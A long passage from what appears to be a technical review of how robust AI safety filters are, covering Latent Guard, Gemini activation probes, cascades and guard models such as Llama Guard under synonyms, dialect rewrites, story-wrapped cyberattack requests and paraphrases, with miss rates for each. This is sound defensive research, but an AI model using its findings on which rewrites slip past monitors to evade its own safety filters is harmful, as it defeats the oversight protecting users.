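One result suggests that training against pixel changes has benefits beyond the small ball it covers. Croce and colleagues also tested CLIP on a dataset in which people had judged which of two pictures was more like a third. Ordinary CLIP matched people's judgments 87.2% of the time and the robust version 90.6%, without any training on such judgments. The researchers suspect that the training suppresses features that carry no meaning and leaves the ones that people rely on. If so, it could help a little with changes well outside the ball. But the robust version was worse at naming what was in a picture, with accuracy on ImageNet falling from 71.8% to 62.6%. The evidence for a link between pixel robustness and meaning is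 therefore mixed, and all of it concerns images.

### Changing concepts instead of pixels

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "curved beak" or "striped wing", and then uses only that list to choose a label. Researchers have disagreed about whether this design makes a classifier more robust. Some had reported that it makes the final label harder to change. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe attacks that erase or introduce a concept without changing the final label, so the model gives the right answer for the wrong stated reasons. Of the ten designs they compare, they credit only two with robustness to such changes.

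Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretable but Fragile?* that the two sides were measuring different things. They compared a standard image classifier with a concept bottleneck model built on the same underlying network. Neither is a safety filter, but the comparison is relevant to whether naming the concepts makes a classifier harder to fool.

The test pictures came from an image generator, which turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture. The generator allowed two kinds of change. The "geometric" change added a step of limited L2 length to the latent code. The "semantic" change flipped randomly chosen concepts in an extra layer of the generator, which represents named concepts as present or absent, and the generator then made the picture again.

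They used two datasets. CUB has 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, and they worked with 15 of its concepts. RIVAL-10 has about 26,000 photos in ten much broader categories, with 18 concepts. They kept only the generated pictures on which the two models agreed and used the shared answer as the reference.

Three measures describe the effect of each change. The concept flip rate is the average number of concepts that changed in the generator. Decision function sensitivity is the average L2 distance that the bottleneck's own concept scores moved. The prediction flip rate is the share of pictures whose predicted label changed. It is an average over random changes, so it is lower than the share of pictures for which at least one change of that size would alter the label.

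The table gives some of the results for birds.

| Change | Concepts changed (average) | Prediction flip rate, standard | Prediction flip rate, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent step of 0.05 | 0.40 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Latent step of 0.3 | 2.14 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| Latent step of 0.8 | 4.10 | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| 1 concept flipped | 1 | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| 5 concepts flipped | 5 | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| 10 concepts flipped | 10 | 90.0% | 90.4% |

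The bottleneck changed its prediction more often than the other model at all nine sizes the researchers tried. Each difference was statistically significant at the 5% level on its own. Because running nine tests makes a chance finding more likely, the researchers applied a standard correction, and only the difference of 2.3 percentage points with five concepts flipped remained significant (corrected p-value 0.032). Even that difference may be less certain than it looks, because it rests on five groups of 200 pictures that could overlap. The bottleneck is probably slightly less stable on these birds, but the gap is small compared with the instability of both models.

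On RIVAL-10, latent steps changed at most 0.02% of either model's predictions, and flipping ten concepts changed about 6%. The number of similar categories seems to explain much of the contrast. When the researchers added ten dissimilar categories to RIVAL-10, another standard network, DenseNet-161, changed 0.29% of its predictions at the largest latent step, compared with 8.5% when they added ten similar ones. A safety filter has to separate similar categories, such as weapons instructions and weapons journalism, so a test on easily distinguished categories would overstate its robustness.

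The results also differed when the researchers used an optimizing attacker instead of random changes. The table shows the share of bird pictures that each model still classified correctly.

| Where the attacker could make changes | Size | Standard | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Concept layer | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| Concept layer | 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

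The bottleneck model resisted attacks on the latent code better than the standard model did, but it was more vulnerable to attacks on its concept layer. Under random latent steps it had looked slightly worse than the standard model, so the random test and the latent attack ranked the two models in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as a stress test, not a head-to-head comparison, and report no significance tests for it. They also computed smoothing certificates, which gave neither model a consistent lead. They attribute the mixed results to the bottleneck filtering out some irrelevant variation while giving attackers another layer to target.

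None of these tests measures robustness to rewording, even though the paper calls the concept flips "semantic". Flipping a concept changes what the picture shows. If five of a bird's 15 listed traits change, it may well be a different species, and a good classifier *should* change its answer. The equivalent test for a safety filter would turn a request for weapons instructions into a request for a museum's opening hours, then count the changed verdict as a failure. The latent steps have a milder version of the same problem. A step of 0.3 changed about two of the 15 bird concepts on average, so many of those pictures also changed somewhat in meaning.

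A large distance can also be misleading. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) applies a version of the distance formula from the refund example to a bottleneck with 312 bird concepts, each scored between 0 and 1. A new training method reportedly raised the smallest successful change from 0.46 to over 4,200, while accuracy stayed within 2.2% of the original. But two lists of 312 numbers between 0 and 1 can't be more than $\sqrt{312}$, or about 17.7, apart. The reported figure therefore can't be how far an attacker would have to move the scores, because if the nearest boundary were 4,200 away, the model would give every possible bird the same label and couldn't have stayed accurate.

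### What a pass is worth

Geometric tests are still worth running. They need no human raters or judge model, a tester can repeat them exactly after every update, and a failure is hard to dismiss. LAION's detector looked nearly perfect on ordinary images, but a change that people can barely see defeated it completely. Such a detector won't stop a capable attacker who has a copy of it, and we can conclude this without testing paraphrases or redrawn pictures.

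Small geometric changes can also reveal problems that have nothing to do with attackers. A filter trained on one version of a model's embeddings may stop working when the developer updates the model, because the same text now produces slightly different embeddings. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) imitates such updates by adding random noise to every embedding, moving all embeddings in the same direction, or rotating them. It reports a "catastrophic collapse" of safety classifiers under this kind of drift.

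For text, though, testing small steps in embedding space can make a filter look weaker or stronger than it is. Every list of pixel values is a picture that somebody could upload, but most points in an embedding space don't correspond to any sentence, so a filter may fail at a point that no message can reach. More often, the worry is that the filter looks too strong, because the messages that matter lie outside the ball of small changes being tested.

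Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, used datasets that included 3,400 ways of asking a chatbot whether it is human and 989 medical questions. They drew a small cube around the embedding of each sentence, extending 0.005 in every direction. Then they generated many variants of the sentences and counted how many had embeddings inside *any* of the cubes.

| Dataset | Variants inside cubes of 0.005 | Variants inside cubes of 0.05 |
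|---|---|---|
| "Are you human?" questions | 2,821 of 144,500 (2.0%) | 55,592 of 144,500 (38.5%) |
| Medical questions | 10 of 11,209 (0.09%) | 3,194 of 11,209 (28.5%) |

A verification program proved that the classifier's verdict was constant across 89% of the small cubes in the first dataset and 98% in the second. Even a perfect result could leave 98% or more of the variants untested, because they lie outside the small cubes. Cubes ten times wider contained many more variants, but the program could then prove almost nothing.

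The variants are a rough stand-in for rewrites with the same meaning. Most of the methods that produced them made typing errors or small changes to words, and one inserted negations, which can reverse the meaning. Someone trying to get past a filter can replace every word in the sentence, which would presumably move it further from the original than a typo does.

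## Do filters that look for concepts inside a model catch rewritten requests?

A rewrite can replace every word of a request and still leave the model's internal representation close to that of the original. Filters that read embeddings or activations depend on this similarity. Latent Guard reads the embeddings from an image generator's text encoder, and Google's probes read the activations of Gemini. The developers tested both on kinds of rewrites that were not in the training data.

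### How Latent Guard finds a concept in a prompt

An image generator's text encoder turns each token of a prompt into an embedding. Liu and colleagues froze this encoder, so training changed only the small layer they added on top. That layer takes one prompt and one listed concept at a time and applies cross-attention, a calculation that gives more weight to the tokens most relevant to the concept. It computes a query $q$ from the concept, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ from each token $j$ of the prompt, all of them lists of $d$ numbers. The prompt's new embedding $h_p$ is a weighted average of the values:

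$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad h_p = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

Each concept has its own embedding, $h_c$. The filter blocks a prompt if the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding, $h_p$, and $h_c$ exceeds a threshold for any concept on the list. The attention layer runs 16 attention calculations in parallel and combines the results.

Suppose a children's hospital blocks the concept "clown" in its image generator because clowns frighten some patients. Let $h_c$ be (1, 0) and the threshold be 0.5. In the prompt "a clown eats soup", the words "a", "eats" and "soup" each have a match score (the number inside the exponential) of 0 and a value of (0, 1). "Clown" has a match score of 3 and a value of (1, 0), so its weight is $e^3/(e^3+3)$, or 0.87. The table also includes "jester", with a match score of 2 and a value of (0.8, 0.6), and "waiter",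 with the same match score and value as "a", "eats" and "soup".

| Prompt | Weight on the person | $h_p$ | Similarity to "clown" | Verdict | Similarity if all words had equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a clown eats soup" | 0.87 | (0.87, 0.13) | 0.99 | Block | 0.32 |
| "a jester eats soup" | 0.71 | (0.57, 0.72) | 0.62 | Block | 0.22 |
| "a waiter eats soup" | 0.25 | (0, 1) | 0 | Allow | 0 |

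With equal weights, the three harmless words would outweigh "clown" and the filter would allow all three prompts.

The layer learns its weights from pairs of prompts. A language model wrote an unsafe prompt for each concept, then made a safe version by removing only the concept. In Liu and colleagues' example, "a man gets murdered" becomes "a man gets kissed". Contrastive training moves the concept's embedding towards that of its unsafe prompt and away from those of the safe version and the other prompts in the batch. The layer can't do well by recognizing "a man gets", because those words appear in both prompts.

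### Synonyms and optimized text

The full dataset has 226,104 prompts and 723 concepts, including 145 that Liu and colleagues held out of training. They trained the filter only on prompts that state the concept outright. The test sets are half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. To test the held-out concepts, they added them to the filter's list without retraining the filter.

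| Filter | Stated outright | Synonym | Optimized text | Held out: stated outright | Held out: synonym | Held out: optimized text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| Word list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Plain CLIP similarity | 62.8% | 55.7% | 50.4% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| BERTScore | 63.2% | 54.9% | 50.9% | 73.9% | 59.4% | 51.2% |
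| Language model with 7 billion parameters | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |

Across the first three test sets, the miss rate changed by twice as much as accuracy. These sets share the same harmless prompts, and Latent Guard used one threshold throughout, so its false alarms were the same in each. Any fall in accuracy therefore comes from extra misses among the harmful prompts, which make up half of each set. Synonyms raised Latent Guard's miss rate by about 8 percentage points and the word list's by about 51.

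Latent Guard was almost as accurate on named concepts added after training (86.7%) as on named concepts it had trained on (86.8%), but its accuracy fell by 4 points when prompts reworded a trained concept. The filter seems to have learned to match concepts to prompts in general, though it does so a little less well when the prompt uses another word for the concept.

The attack algorithm behind the optimized text targeted the text encoder rather than Latent Guard, so the results don't show how the filter would handle an attack designed to evade it. The algorithm searched for strings with the same embedding as the original prompt, and so tried to preserve the information Latent Guard uses. The match was probably far from exact, since the AUC of plain CLIP similarity fell from 0.697 to 0.504, so Latent Guard's AUC of 0.908 is still some evidence of robustness. An attacker targeting Latent Guard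 would look for text that still produces the harmful picture but moves $h_p$ away from $h_c$.

The most informative experiment removed the safe counterparts of the unsafe prompts from training. The AUC fell only from 0.985 to 0.922 on prompts that state the concept outright, but from 0.914 to 0.607 on synonyms and from 0.908 to 0.587 on optimized text. Without the safe counterparts, the layer apparently learned to match something close to the words themselves. A developer who tested only on plainly worded prompts would have missed the larger drops.

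### Later tests and later image filters

Latent Guard did less well on data from elsewhere. In Liu and colleagues' own tests on two public datasets, it was 79.4% and 70.1% accurate after they retuned the threshold for each. With a random half of the concepts on its list, accuracy fell to 60.0% and 62.9%.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, retested Latent Guard on 647 harmful prompts from I2P, the same collection used in the 70.1% test, and 647 harmless captions. Its accuracy was 57.3% on this set and 61.3% on a second set built with existing attacks. A different threshold explains part of the gap between 57.3% and 70.1%, but probably not all of it, because the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was also lower (0.669 against 0.749).

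In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used dialect to reword prompts while keeping their meaning. GPT-5.4 translated 2,216 harmful prompts and 2,400 harmless ones from standard American English into five other varieties of English. The table shows miss rates calculated from their results at the default thresholds and includes OpenAI's moderation service for comparison.

| Variety of English | Latent Guard, miss rate | Latent Guard, false alarm rate | OpenAI moderation, miss rate |
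|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 62.7% | 3.8% | 70.0% |
| African American | 47.6% | 8.1% | 73.1% |
| Chicano | 54.8% | 2.8% | 71.8% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 58.1% | 8.6% | 71.5% |
| Indian | 65.4% | 1.3% | 70.2% |
| Jamaican | 58.3% | 6.5% | 74.6% |

Latent Guard missed fewer harmful prompts in four of the five dialects, but in three of those four it also flagged more harmless prompts. Even the drop in misses is a failure of invariance, because the filter's results changed with the dialect. The OpenAI service missed slightly more harmful prompts in every dialect.

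Kim and colleagues also added enough typos to move each prompt's CLIP embedding about as far as the dialect had. Typos matched to African American English raised Latent Guard's miss rate by 3.6 points, while the dialect itself lowered it by 15.1. So the distance an embedding moves is a poor predictor of whether the filter will catch a prompt, even when the rewrite is natural. No native speakers checked the dialect translations, but Kim and colleagues translated them back into standard English with a different model and found little change in meaning or toxicity.

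Among more recent image filters, *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) keeps the earlier approach of comparing a prompt with harmful and harmless concepts in the generator's representation space. Yang and colleagues' detector uses a later stage of generation. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, and at each step a network predicts the noise to remove. The detector classifies this predicted noise at step 5 of 50. The rationale is that an attack may disguise the text, but it fails unless the generator still moves towards the harmful picture.

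The detector was trained on 1,400 plain harmful prompts and 1,400 harmless captions, with no attacks. It was right on 91.0% of the plain test set and 93.9% of the set built with five existing attack methods, none of which targeted this detector. In training and in both tests, the harmful prompts came from a collection written for image generators, and the harmless ones were captions that people wrote for photographs. The detector could therefore score well by telling the two styles apart. Testing it on harmless prompts written for image generators would show whether it does.

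*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba that classifies the text encoder's embeddings, alters the embeddings of borderline prompts to make a safe picture more likely, and checks the half-finished picture. Across five generators, 97.9% to 98.8% of requests were blocked or produced a safe picture, compared with 44% to 57% without a filter. The system blocked or visibly altered 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests. A conventional pair of filters, one for the prompt and one for the finished picture, was about as safe but affected 9.3% to 10.6% of harmless requests.

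A model wrote both the training and test prompts by describing real pictures, so none were worded to get past a filter. Every copyrighted-character prompt that the system should catch names the character directly. Wang and colleagues list robustness to adversarial rewriting as future work. Their results are good evidence of how the filter handles ordinary traffic, but little evidence of how it handles people trying to avoid it.

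### Probes that read Gemini's activations

Kramár and colleagues compared several probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The simple averaging probe described earlier gives every token equal weight, while an attention probe lets some tokens count for more. The attention probe passes the activations $x_j$ at each of the input's $n$ tokens through a small neural network to get $y_j$, then uses two learned lists of numbers. One, $q$, determines how much weight a token gets. The other, $v$, determines how harmful it looks:

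$$f_{\text{attention}} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q \cdot y_j}}.$$

The probe that the researchers selected does the same calculation inside a window of ten tokens, slides the window along the input and keeps the highest result:

$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_{t}\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}.$$

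The real versions use several pairs of $q$ and $v$ and combine the results.

A made-up input shows why the window matters. Ten consecutive harmful tokens each have a harm value of 5 and an attention score ($q \cdot y_j$) of 3. All other tokens have a harm value of −1 and an attention score of 0. Each probe blocks the input if its score is above 0.

| Length of input | Averaging | Attention | Rolling window |
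|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 2.00 | 4.72 | 5 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.94 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 2,000 tokens | −0.97 | −0.45 | 5 |

Attention delays the dilution but doesn't prevent it. The real probes followed the same pattern on very long inputs. The attention probe missed 87.9% of the attacks, not much better than the averaging probe, while the rolling-window probe missed 3.0%. But because the rolling-window probe uses the maximum, every window in a harmless document is another chance for a false alarm, and the long harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

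The researchers deliberately made the test differ from training in several ways, including by using inputs of that length. They trained the probes on about 3,200 examples: short attack requests, short ordinary requests and a few longer conversations. They chose thresholds using only short inputs. Very long inputs, existing jailbreaks and narrative rewrites appeared only in the test.

To test existing jailbreaks, the researchers applied a list of published prompt alterations to the short attacks in the test set. For the narrative rewrites, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to work each attack request naturally into a story-like prompt, and an automatic rater to check that the reply was still harmful. The narrative test set has 431 items.

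### Familiar jailbreaks and unfamiliar stories

The table gives miss rates on three kinds of attack and false alarm rates on three kinds of harmless input. Two of the probes use the highest-scoring token instead of the weighted average at test time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model from 2025, followed written instructions to classify the inputs.

| Classifier | Missed: plain attacks | Missed: existing jailbreaks | Missed: narratives | False alarms: short ordinary requests | False alarms: long ordinary requests | False alarms: security conversations |
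|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling window (selected) | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 0.7% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| Rolling window, highest token | 8.12% | 3.58% | 22.97% | 0.5% | 1.85% | 11.48% |
| Attention, highest token | 8.35% | 0.8% | 3.94% | 1.88% | 43.97% | 70.49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 19.67% |

The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of plain attacks. Of the 431 narratives, the probe missed 183 and Flash missed 89. A developer who compared the two only on plain attacks would not have seen this difference.

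The selected probe missed fewer jailbreaks than plain attacks, which is odd because a jailbreak that only disguised the request should have made it harder to detect. Perhaps the probe responds to the alterations themselves rather than to the request underneath. The test can't settle this because it doesn't include harmless requests altered in the same way. If the probe flagged those too, its 2.41% would mostly reflect an ability to recognize familiar jailbreaks, not cyberattacks. The same control would help with narratives, since a probe might flag all fiction about hacking.

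The attention probe with the highest-token rule had a miss rate of only 3.94% on attacks written as stories, but it also flagged 44% of long ordinary requests and 70% of harmless conversations about security. A filter that blocks most security conversations will catch most disguised attacks too, so the low miss rate is weak evidence that the probe can recognize an attack within a story.

Changing the threshold had a large effect even on a single design. In an earlier version of the study, Kramár and colleagues gave misses a fifth of the weight they later used. With that weighting, the rolling-window probe's false alarm rate on short ordinary requests was 0.21% instead of 0.7%, but it missed 16.7% of plain attacks and 69.6% of narratives. Narrative requests probably score closer to the threshold than plain ones, or are already missed, so an operator who allows fewer false alarms can lose most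 of the protection against them.

The narrower comparisons need some caution because each result comes from the best of 100 training runs, judged on the validation data, and another set of runs could give noticeably different numbers. The highest-token version of the rolling-window probe looks better on narratives than the version the researchers selected, which they preferred because its overall error varied less.

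Kramár and colleagues call the narrative set "adaptive", though the final version isn't adjusted to each probe. They first gave an attacker model up to ten turns per request and told it whether each attempt had passed the monitor and produced a harmful reply. For a request where 4 of 20 first turns succeed, ten independent attempts without this feedback would succeed at least once about 89% of the time. Across 100 requests, such repetition did better on average than the ten turns with feedback, so the researchers kept a single turn. An automated search for better attacker instructions then raised the single-turn success rate from 20% to 26%. The 42.46% miss rate is therefore for one attempt per request by a fairly simple attacker, and an attacker who can keep trying should do better.

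### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

Flash did better on narratives, but running a language model on every request is expensive. A cascade uses the probe's score $s$ to decide which requests are worth the cost. It needs two thresholds:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{block} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2. \end{cases}$$

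Kramár and colleagues found that a probe and Flash together had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when roughly 8% of inputs were sent to Flash. The error bars are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

A cascade can help with rewritten requests only if the rewrite leaves the probe unsure. Let $m$ be the language model's miss rate on the harmful requests that reach it. The cascade's miss rate is then

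$$\Pr[s \le \tau_1] + m\,\Pr[\tau_1 < s < \tau_2],$$

where both probabilities are over harmful requests. Suppose that out of 100 rewritten requests, 30 score below $\tau_1$, 50 fall in the middle and 20 score above $\tau_2$. If the language model misses a fifth of those it receives, the cascade misses 30 + 10 = 40. Even a perfect language model would leave 30. An operator can lower $\tau_1$ to send more requests on, at a higher cost, but for narratives the important number is how many the probe confidently allows. A low overall error doesn't reveal it, because that average also covers plain attacks, ordinary traffic and several other kinds of input.

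*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) studied cascades for a broader concept: conversations in which a model's output could cause significant harm, such as requests for medical advice, whether or not the user meant any harm. The probes used activations from one layer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and were trained on examples written by GPT-4o. On six outside datasets, the best probes had an average AUC above 0.91, roughly matching language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters with about a millionth of the compute.

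At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using probes as a first filter, as in Anthropic's two-stage system, and setting the probes' false alarm rate at 20% to 40%, where they catch far more cases.

The cascade sends the inputs whose probe scores are closest to the median to a language model, then averages the two scores. For one fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, sending it 40% of the inputs worked as well as sending it all of them. Adding a language model that was *worse* than the probe also improved the results, so the two must have made different mistakes. This is encouraging for rewritten requests, because a rewrite that gets past one may not get past the other.

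McKenzie and colleagues also wrote about a hundred difficult examples by hand. One was a question about whether it was wrong to use an emergency exit to collect a food delivery. The probe classified it as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Joking language in a serious request sometimes lowered its score, as did a harmless request placed next to it. These examples don't provide an error rate, but they show that a probe with good average results can rely on single words. The researchers had tried to prevent this by filtering out training examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label.

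### Known and unknown rewrites

There is a good argument that filters of this kind *could* catch any successful rewrite. An attack works only if the model recovers the harmful request well enough to act on it, so the information must be somewhere in the model. An image generator can't draw a forbidden scene without representing the scene internally, and Gemini can't give a harmful answer to a question hidden in a story without first identifying the question.

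Even if the model represents the meaning of a rewritten request, a filter trained on plain requests may not detect it. The probes for Gemini read one layer, about halfway through the model. At that point, the model may not yet have interpreted the story as a clear request, or it may work out what to do only as it writes its answer. Or the layer may hold the information in a form that the probe never learned to read. The results favor this last explanation for at least some of the misses, because the highest-token version of the rolling-window probe read the same layer and missed about half as many narratives at similar false alarm rates on ordinary requests.

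Latent Guard's results are consistent with this. Its synonyms and optimized strings left the concept in a part of the encoder's representation that the filter had learned to use, and the filter learned to use that part because it was trained with safe twins. Without the twins, a filter trained on the same encoder is only a little better than chance on synonyms, even though the encoder holds the same information.

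Developers may need only a few training examples to cover the kinds of rewrites they know about. Kim and colleagues trained a small text classifier on standard American English alone and found that its false alarm rates on the five dialects differed from the standard rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data, with the total held constant, the average difference was 0.1 points. The task was easy, with accuracy near 100%, so a filter for a harder task might need more dialect prompts. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes with as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probes would be used.

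Both remedies start with collecting examples of the new form. This was possible for the dialects and the new settings because they already existed, but an attacker chooses the form and has every reason to choose one that isn't in the training data.

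## How often do guard models change their verdict when only the wording changes?

Guard models have a language model's general knowledge of synonyms and style, so they ought to handle rewording better than a word list or a small probe. To test this, researchers reword a text, keep its meaning fixed and count the changed verdicts. A common measure is the label flip rate, the share of original texts for which at least one rewrite gets a different verdict. For $N$ originals $a_1, \dots, a_N$, each with its own set of paraphrases $A_i$,

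$$\text{label flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\, i : f(a') \neq f(a_i) \text{ for some } a' \in A_i \,\}.$$

The flip rate, meaning the share of originals whose verdict changes under at least one paraphrase, depends on how many paraphrases each original has. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, the flip rate would be 5% with one paraphrase per original and about 40% ($1 - 0.95^{10}$) with ten.

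### Flips among ordinary paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models on responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hateful and harmless statements. They used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to write the responses, paraphrase them, and then check which paraphrases kept the meaning. Each guard scored every text from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and a score below 0.5 counted as an "unsafe" verdict. The table shows flip rates for original responses that scored up to 0.25 (confidently unsafe), between 0.25 and 0.75 (ambiguous), and 0.75 or more (confidently safe).

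| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

A small change in score can cross the threshold in the ambiguous bin, so flips there are unsurprising. Flips in the confidently unsafe bin are alarming, because a paraphrase has to move the score by at least 0.25 to change the verdict.

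Those percentages probably describe very few responses. The paper doesn't give the bin sizes, but the percentages constrain them. Granite Guardian's 0.06% requires at least about 1,500 responses, so the confidently safe bin is large. For Llama Guard 3 8B, Pinneri and Louizos also report that 59.09% of all "unsafe" verdicts flipped, which takes at least 22 verdicts (13 out of 22). If there were only 22, the confidently unsafe bin could hold at most 18 responses. A 95% confidence interval around 9 out of 18 runs from about 29% to 71%, so the 50% is a rough estimate. It is more certain that "unsafe" verdicts flip more often than "safe" ones, because they flipped far more often in all six models.

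A flip from "unsafe" to "safe" may correct a false alarm rather than create a new miss. When nearly all the responses in a collection score as safe, some of the few low scores will be mistakes. For example, Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Don't let anyone in" a safety score of 0.21 and a paraphrase about preventing unauthorized access 0.90, and the higher score seems more sensible. The responses had no human safety labels, so the flip rate measures inconsistency and can't be converted into a miss rate.

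Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs, people rated only 64% of the pairs that the judge accepted at its basic setting as close in meaning. That figure is low partly because only a quarter of all the pairs in the set were close. If 80% of the machine-written paraphrases kept the meaning, a judge with the same error rates would be right about 96% of the time when it accepted one. The actual figure could be lower, because near misses are probably harder to spot than unrelated sentences.

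Two smaller sets of paraphrases, which people wrote and checked, avoid this problem. One set contains different ways of declining to answer. Llama Guard 3 8B gave each of them an average score above 0.95. But for some prompts, replacing one polite refusal with another changed the score by more than 0.98, which the averages don't show because such large changes are rare.

### Training a guard to be consistent

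Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. If the $n$ paraphrases in a set have scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and $\hat{p}$ is the target for the whole set, training reduces the average distance from the target:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|.$$

The target comes from the guard's own scores, so nobody has to label the texts. However, a guard that scored every text 0.99 would have a loss of zero.

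Using the average as the target pushes a guard towards "safe". Suppose five versions of one response get safety scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. Three of the five verdicts are "unsafe", but the average is 0.55, so training pulls all five towards a score that counts as "safe". The opposite can happen in a mostly safe set with a few low scores, but such sets are uncommon because "safe" verdicts rarely flip. Overall, averaging therefore raises more low scores than it lowers high ones. This would explain the drift towards "safe" that Pinneri and Louizos observed. After training on averages, some guards no longer scored any of the original responses as confidently unsafe.

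Their alternative, the skew-aware target, depends on which side the outliers are on. It converts each score to log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and measures skewness from the quartiles $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$:

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{Q_3 + Q_1 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}.$$

In the example, the quartiles are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.90, or −0.85, −0.41 and 2.20 in log-odds, which gives a skewness of 0.71. A positive value means that a few versions score much safer than the rest. To discount those versions, the method sets the target at the 25th percentile, here 0.30, so training pulls the set towards "unsafe". For a roughly symmetric set, the target is the 40th percentile. If a few versions score much lower than the rest, it is the 75th. When a paraphrase scores low because it has become harmful, this last rule trains the guard to let it through.

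On BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, the skew-aware target raised the accuracy of Llama Guard 3 8B from 72.5% to 74.5%. Accuracy also rose for four of the other five guards and barely changed for the smaller Granite Guardian.

The main reported gain in consistency is a drop in Llama Guard 3 8B's average flip rate from 44.5% to 24.7% after training. This average weights the three bins equally, so a handful of confidently unsafe responses count as much as hundreds or thousands of safe ones. The three rates after training (22.2%, 60.8% and 0.56%) also average about 28%, not 24.7%. Splitting the responses at the 0.5 threshold gives a clearer comparison.

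| Guard model | "Unsafe" verdicts that flip, before | After | "Safe" verdicts that flip, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% | 50.0% | 0.54% | 1.59% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% | 36.8% | 1.29% | 2.90% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 65.4% | 1.48% | 2.33% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67.4% | 46.8% | 4.28% | 3.63% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% | 35.7% | 1.09% | 1.78% |
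| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.84% | 3.56% |

After training, "unsafe" verdicts became more stable in all six models, but "safe" verdicts became less stable in five of them. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the total number of flips may have risen. Among 1,500 safe responses, an increase in the flip rate from 0.54% to 1.59% adds about 16 flips. If only 13 "unsafe" verdicts flipped before training, training could have removed at most 13.

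Flip rates by bin can also improve without any change in verdicts. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident scores, divides every score's log-odds by the same number. With a divisor of 5, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.39 and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.61, so no score crosses 0.5. Yet the scaling lowered ShieldGemma 9B's average flip rate from 29.8% to 1.1%, because it moved many stable responses into the ambiguous bin and the least stable ones out of the confident bins. At the threshold, 59.4% of "unsafe" verdicts still flipped.

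Pinneri and Louizos tested whether the training carried over to unfamiliar styles by rewriting responses as Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. Flip rates for confidently unsafe responses fell in all six guards. Flip rates for confidently safe responses rose in three: from 6.5% to 10.0% in Llama Guard 3 8B, from 13.3% to 17.0% in the 1B version and from 18.9% to 26.9% in the larger Granite Guardian. Even before training, unusual styles flipped verdicts much more often than ordinary paraphrases did. Llama Guard 3 8B's flip rate for confidently safe responses was 0.25% with ordinary paraphrases and 6.5% with the new styles.

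### Typos, disguised words and hints

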